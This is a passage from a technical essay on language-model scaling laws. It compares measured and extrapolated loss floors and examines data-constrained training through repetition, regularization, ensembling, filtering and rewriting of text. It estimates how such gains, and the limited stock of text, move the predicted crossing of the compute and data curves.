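| Zhong and colleagues | Reddit fiction | 0.9 to 1.2 | measured loss, an upper limit |
| *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* | Gutenberg prose, 27 symbols | 0.77 | statistical estimate without a language model |
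| Hoffmann and colleagues | OpenWebText2 | 0.65 | Chinchilla's measured loss, an upper limit |
| Kaplan and colleagues | WebText2 | 0.57 | L*, extrapolated |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | web pages from 2026 | 0.46 | assumed floor |

The fourth and fifth rows are the closest comparison because the two collections are so similar. Chinchilla's loss of 0.65 bits would be about 1.9 nats per WebText2 token, so by 2022 it was within 15% of L* on this kind of text. This is consistent with L* being the entropy.

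The last row's floor of 0.46 bits per character is about 1.4 nats per token at 4.3 characters per token, well below 1.7. But that floor is an assumption about newer web pages, some of which were probably written by AI, which may make them easier to predict. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* gives long-form prose by GPT-5 an entropy of 0.74 bits, slightly lower than the 0.77 for human prose.

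### Would reaching the floor mean the best possible model?

Even if L* were the entropy, models at the crossing would have reached their best possible performance only at predicting text. Their performance on other tasks might still improve, since Kaplan and colleagues remarked in their noise example that close to the floor even a small decrease in loss might bring a large improvement in quality.

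Henighan and colleagues found something similar in images. They trained models of different sizes to predict pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, one colour value at a time. Then they replaced each model's output layer with a simple classifier and trained the whole network further (fine-tuning) to name the object in ImageNet pictures. Above about 10 million parameters, the prediction loss was already flattening towards its floor, but the classification error kept falling as a power law well past that size.

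On the fitted curve, going from 10 million to 100 million parameters lowers the prediction loss by only about 2%, from 2.41 to 2.36 nats per colour value, with a floor at 2.20. But each picture has 3,072 colour values, so that 2% adds up to about 170 nats per picture. Identifying one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories takes at most 6.9 nats. Most of a picture's entropy is in fine detail unrelated to what it shows, and the part that matters for classification can easily be in the last few per cent of the loss.

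They also trained the same networks on classification from scratch. Learning to predict pictures first made almost no difference for small models but helped large ones a great deal, which overfitted when trained from scratch. Henighan and colleagues therefore mention a second explanation, that the earlier training helps mainly by preventing overfitting. If so, scale would still help near the floor, but the result would be weaker evidence that the last bits of loss contain the important information.

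Text may behave differently from images, because a much larger share of its information is about meaning. Chinchilla scored much higher than Gopher on MMLU with only slightly lower loss, which is consistent with this. But Chinchilla's loss was still about 0.16 nats above the refitted floor, so the comparison doesn't show what happens closer to the floor. No language model has come close enough to a known floor for anyone to repeat the image experiment with text.

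## Can the data-limited curve itself be lowered?

The data-limited curve can be lowered, at least on small datasets. The 2020 curve, L(D), gives the loss that one training recipe reached with D tokens, and newer recipes reach a lower loss with the same text. On 200 million tokens, researchers at Stanford found a gain equivalent to having about five times as much text. If that gain carried over to the scale of the crossing, C* would move from about 10^4 to about 6 × 10^6 PF-days. A lower curve would also help a developer who had run out of text, but the 2020 paper addressed a different problem, because its training plan used far less text than existed.

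### One recipe's curve

Kaplan and colleagues measured L(D) with a single training recipe and an untuned dropout rate, which they warned might affect the results, so the curve may not be the true lower limit that the argument for the crossing assumes. Dropout is a form of regularization, which discourages a model from memorising its training text. A small dataset usually needs more regularization than a large one because the model sees each passage more often. The measured curve may be too high because of weak regularization, as well as too steep because of the learning-rate schedule.

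Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, define the limit more carefully, as the lowest loss that a given architecture, type of optimizer and source of text can reach over every choice of epochs, learning rate and regularization. Standard settings can give a loss far above this limit. On 100 million tokens, a model with 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.88 nats with the usual weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. When the researchers tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and number of epochs, the same model reached 3.42.

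That result also changed how ordinary language models compare with diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens. Diffusion models had seemed better at learning from scarce text. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 nats, beating the ordinary model of the same size. Stronger weight decay lowered the diffusion model's loss to 3.48, about level with the ordinary model, since a diffusion model's reported loss is only an upper limit on its true loss.

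### Reusing the same text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, carried out the first large study of repeated text after Chinchilla, with over 400 models of up to 8.7 billion parameters. Their largest model made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than after one pass over 178 billion. They described the value of repetition with a formula for effective data,

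D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is about 15. The first few repeats count almost as much as fresh text, but all further passes together can never make the dataset worth more than 16 times its size.

In this formula, repeating data eventually stops helping but never increases the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues did see the loss rise when a model was trained for too many epochs or had too many parameters, and they acknowledged that the formula leaves this out.

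*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for repeated data to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest version, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, where R is the number of repeats, N is the size of the model and U is the amount of unique text. In one comparison, a 700-million-parameter model trained on 500 million tokens had a perplexity of 18.48 after a run of 5 epochs and 20.44 after a run of 10, an increase in loss of 0.10 nats despite the extra compute. Using the larger compute budget to train a 2.2-billion-parameter model for 3 epochs gave a perplexity of 17.73.

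In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text without relying on a fitted law. For each repeated run, they found how much fresh text a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh ones. When the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare did worse than a single pass over the same text, a result the 2023 formula can't reproduce.

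The order of the repeats also affects the data-limited loss, even when the model, dataset and number of epochs are fixed. Chai and Xiong found that replaying one part of the dataset several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading out the same repeats.

The early stopping used in 2020 avoids the worst effects of repetition, but it can't show what a better-regularized run would have reached.

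### A best model size for each dataset

The law in *Practical Scaling Laws*, by Bryant and Liu, predicts the lowest loss a model reaches during training, which makes it a close match for the early-stopped curve of 2020. It separates the unique tokens, D, from the total processed, T:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h),

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ.

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three parts of h describe a model that is too small, a run that is too short, and overfitting.

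With unlimited training, the middle part disappears. A larger model then reduces the first part but increases overfitting, so each dataset has a best model size. Setting the derivative to zero gives

best N ∝ D^(δ/(α + γ)).

Any larger model has a higher loss, no matter how long it trains. In the 2020 joint law, by contrast, L(D) is the loss of an infinitely large model. The new overfitting term resembles the 2020 ratio N^0.74/D, but Bryant and Liu fit the exponents for model size and data separately.

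They tested the law on four sets of their own runs and five published sets for language models. It had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests of extrapolation to more compute or data. On the published runs with repeated text, its error for the largest datasets was about 4.6%, compared with 6.9% for Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. The rise in loss is easiest to see on a small image task, recognising handwritten digits, where the best model for 60,000 images had about 250,000 parameters.

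The constants, and therefore the best size, hold only for one training recipe. Chai and Xiong also kept their recipe fixed, and predicted that with 500 million unique tokens the loss would be lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. But Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. A model that is too large under one recipe may be a good size under another, so these laws don't establish the lowest loss that training on a given text can reach.

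### Getting more from 200 million tokens

Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* how low the loss could go with limited text and unlimited compute. They fixed the dataset at 200 million tokens of web text and began with a standard recipe, tuning the learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. More epochs eventually raised the loss. Larger models barely helped, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

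They then tuned weight decay as well. The best value for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the standard 0.1. With this change, the loss fell steadily with model size, and the best size predicted by fixed-recipe laws did not appear anywhere in the range they tested. Their fit to four models, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, was

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

with N in billions. The 3.43 is the asymptote, the loss an infinitely large model would reach with this recipe and this text.

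Next, they trained several models on the same text with different random seeds and averaged their outputs, a method called ensembling. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for one infinitely large model. One explanation is that several features of the text can each predict the next token, and a single model tends to rely on only some of them. Models trained from different seeds learn different features.

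| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Best loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Standard weight decay | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 |
| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| Infinitely many models, each infinitely large | 3.17 |

To convert these losses into amounts of text, Kim and colleagues measured the standard recipe's loss at four dataset sizes up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve. By that curve, the standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to match the second row of the table and 5.17 times as much to match the last. The larger figure corresponds to about a billion tokens, which is within the range they measured.

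Xu and colleagues later trained their model to predict the next token both from the normal passage and from a copy with random tokens hidden, which makes it harder to rely on memorised details. The gain over a single well-regularized model was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. It grew with model size, from 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion. Some of this gain may overlap with the gain from ensembling, so multiplying the two factors could overstate the combined gain.

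### How solid is the factor of five?

The last three losses in the table are extrapolations. The extrapolation for the single model is short, since the formula gives a loss of about 3.47 nats for the largest model Kim and colleagues trained, only 0.04 above the asymptote. Fitting three constants to four points is a weak test of the formula, but when they repeated the runs with other seeds, the asymptotes changed by at most 0.02.

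The 3.17 depends on two extrapolations. For each model size, the first fits the loss against the number of models in the ensemble and estimates its asymptote. The second fits a curve through those asymptotes to estimate the effect of making each model infinitely large. But most of the gain doesn't depend on infinite compute, because an actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much text.

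Extrapolation to larger datasets is less certain. Kim and colleagues found that every recipe's loss fell at about the same rate as the amount of text grew, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 and floors of 1.89 to 1.96 nats. If two recipes share an exponent and a floor, the better one needs a fixed fraction of the other's data to reach the same loss, at every scale. But the 2020 plan uses about 250 billion tokens at the crossing, more than 150 times the largest dataset in these experiments.

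Multiplying the data by a constant also reduces loss by less and less as both recipes approach the floor. The standard and best recipes differ by 0.58 nats at 200 million tokens. If that gap shrinks at the fitted rate, it will be about 0.11 nats at 250 billion.

The recipe takes a lot of compute for training, but not necessarily for running the final model. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the original text plus text generated by an ensemble of eight such models. Its loss was 3.36 nats, close to the ensemble's 3.32 and well below the 3.57 of the best ordinary model of its size.

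### Moving the crossing

Suppose that a better recipe makes each token worth five, so the 2020 data curve becomes

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / 5D)^0.095.

This lowers the loss by 14% at every dataset size. At 1 PF-day, the gap between the compute and data curves, measured as the base-10 logarithm of their ratio, widens by 0.095 × log₁₀ 5, or 0.0664, from 0.0986 to 0.1650. The curves still approach each other by 0.0244 for each tenfold increase in compute, so they now meet after about 6.8 such increases (0.1650/0.0244).

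The table repeats the calculation for the other gains, using the appendix formula for the plan's tokens.

| Value of each token | C* (PF-days) | Tokens in the plan | Loss at the crossing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020 curve) | 1.1 × 10^4 | 250 billion | 1.67 |
| 1.3 | 3.1 × 10^4 | 330 billion | 1.58 |
| 2.29 | 2.8 × 10^5 | 590 billion | 1.42 |
| 5 | 6.0 × 10^6 | 1.4 trillion | 1.22 |

A fivefold improvement in the use of text raises the compute at the crossing, C*, more than 500-fold. The new C* is larger than any known or estimated training compute discussed earlier, and a model trained with that much compute under the 2020 plan would have about 115 trillion parameters. With the token formula from the main text of the 2020 paper, C* instead rises from 1.1 × 10^5 to 4.5 × 10^7 PF-days.

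Including an irreducible loss in both curves gives a similar shift. With the original Chinchilla constants and the 2020 plan, the crossing moves from about 2,500 to 900,000 PF-days. With the corrected constants, it moves from about 8,000 to 14 million PF-days.

Kim and colleagues measured the factor of five against models that used standard weight decay, not against the 2020 recipe, which might have had more or less room for improvement.

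Lowering the data curve by a constant factor only delays the contradiction, because it doesn't change how fast the curves approach each other. Removing the crossing while keeping the 2020 plan would require the data exponent to rise from 0.095 to at least 0.185. Kim and colleagues found nearly equal exponents for different recipes, so their results give no sign of such a change.

A lower L(D) would also leave open whether the compute curve continues to the new crossing, because it would show only that the loss predicted there is possible with that much text. Reaching that loss might take many passes and an ensemble of models, whereas compute-optimal training uses one model and one pass.

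### Better text

The 2020 curve is also specific to the text used to fit it. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) made 23 datasets from Common Crawl by filtering out poor pages, removing near-duplicates or having a language model rewrite the text. They trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. The differences in text processing changed the height and steepness of the fitted curves and moved the best number of tokens per parameter by orders of magnitude.

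A dataset that was best for small runs could be worse than others for large ones, so a small test is a poor way to choose text for a large model. Mixtures of rewritten and original text beat either kind alone, though the best proportions changed with scale.

The exact exponents may be unreliable. Across the filtered datasets, each fitted exponent rose and fell with its scale constant, with rank correlations of 0.88 for one pair and 0.96 for the other. Real differences in the text could cause this, but so could a fitting procedure that offsets a steeper curve with a larger constant.

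Adding a different kind of text can also help. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could double the effective amount of training data, even when they tested only on natural language. This supports the commenter's 2020 argument that GitHub would teach a model more than programming. They also found that filtering helped mainly when the original text was noisy.

Stronger regularization mostly helps runs that repeat their data, so it lowers L(D) without doing much for a single-pass run. Better text can help both kinds of run, so whether it moves the crossing, C*, to higher compute depends on which curve falls more.

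### Short of text by choice, or out of it?

A model can have too little text because its developer chose to spend the compute on parameters, or because no more suitable text is available. The crossing predicted in 2020 concerns the first situation, because the compute-optimal plan increased data only as C^0.27, however much text the developer could collect.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimate, gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion in its summary. The figure allows for text quality and the extra value of training on the same text more than once, so the number of unique tokens is smaller.

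At the crossing, the 2020 plan uses 250 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of that stock. By its formula, the plan wouldn't require 300 trillion tokens until about 3 × 10^15 PF-days. Developers avoided the predicted shortage by training smaller models on more text, so they didn't need a better way to learn from scarce data.

Developers may still run out of text eventually. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts typical training sets at 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl at probably more than 100 trillion before filtering. In 2024, Epoch AI gave an 80% chance that developers would be using the full stock of text sometime between 2026 and 2032. It calculated that the stock could support a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10^28 operations, which is about 5.8 × 10^8 PF-days, or 58,000 times the published C*.

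Beyond that point, a developer could still train larger models on the same text. Epoch AI estimates that this would improve performance by as much as using up to 100 times more compute would, before the gains level off. The parallel curves of the Chinchilla law imply a similar limit. An infinitely large model has about half the reducible loss of a compute-optimal one trained on the same text, and compute-optimal training would need about 50 times more compute to achieve the same reduction.

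For a developer who has used all the text, the data growth exponent is zero and the data-limited curve becomes a horizontal line. No split of compute between parameters and fresh tokens can get below that line, so a better training recipe or a new kind of data becomes much more valuable. Kim and colleagues cite growth rates of 3% a year for web text and fourfold a year for training compute. At those rates, a developer who splits compute equally between parameters and data needs about twice as much text each year. A fivefold gain from better training, if it held at that scale, would delay the shortage by a little over two years.
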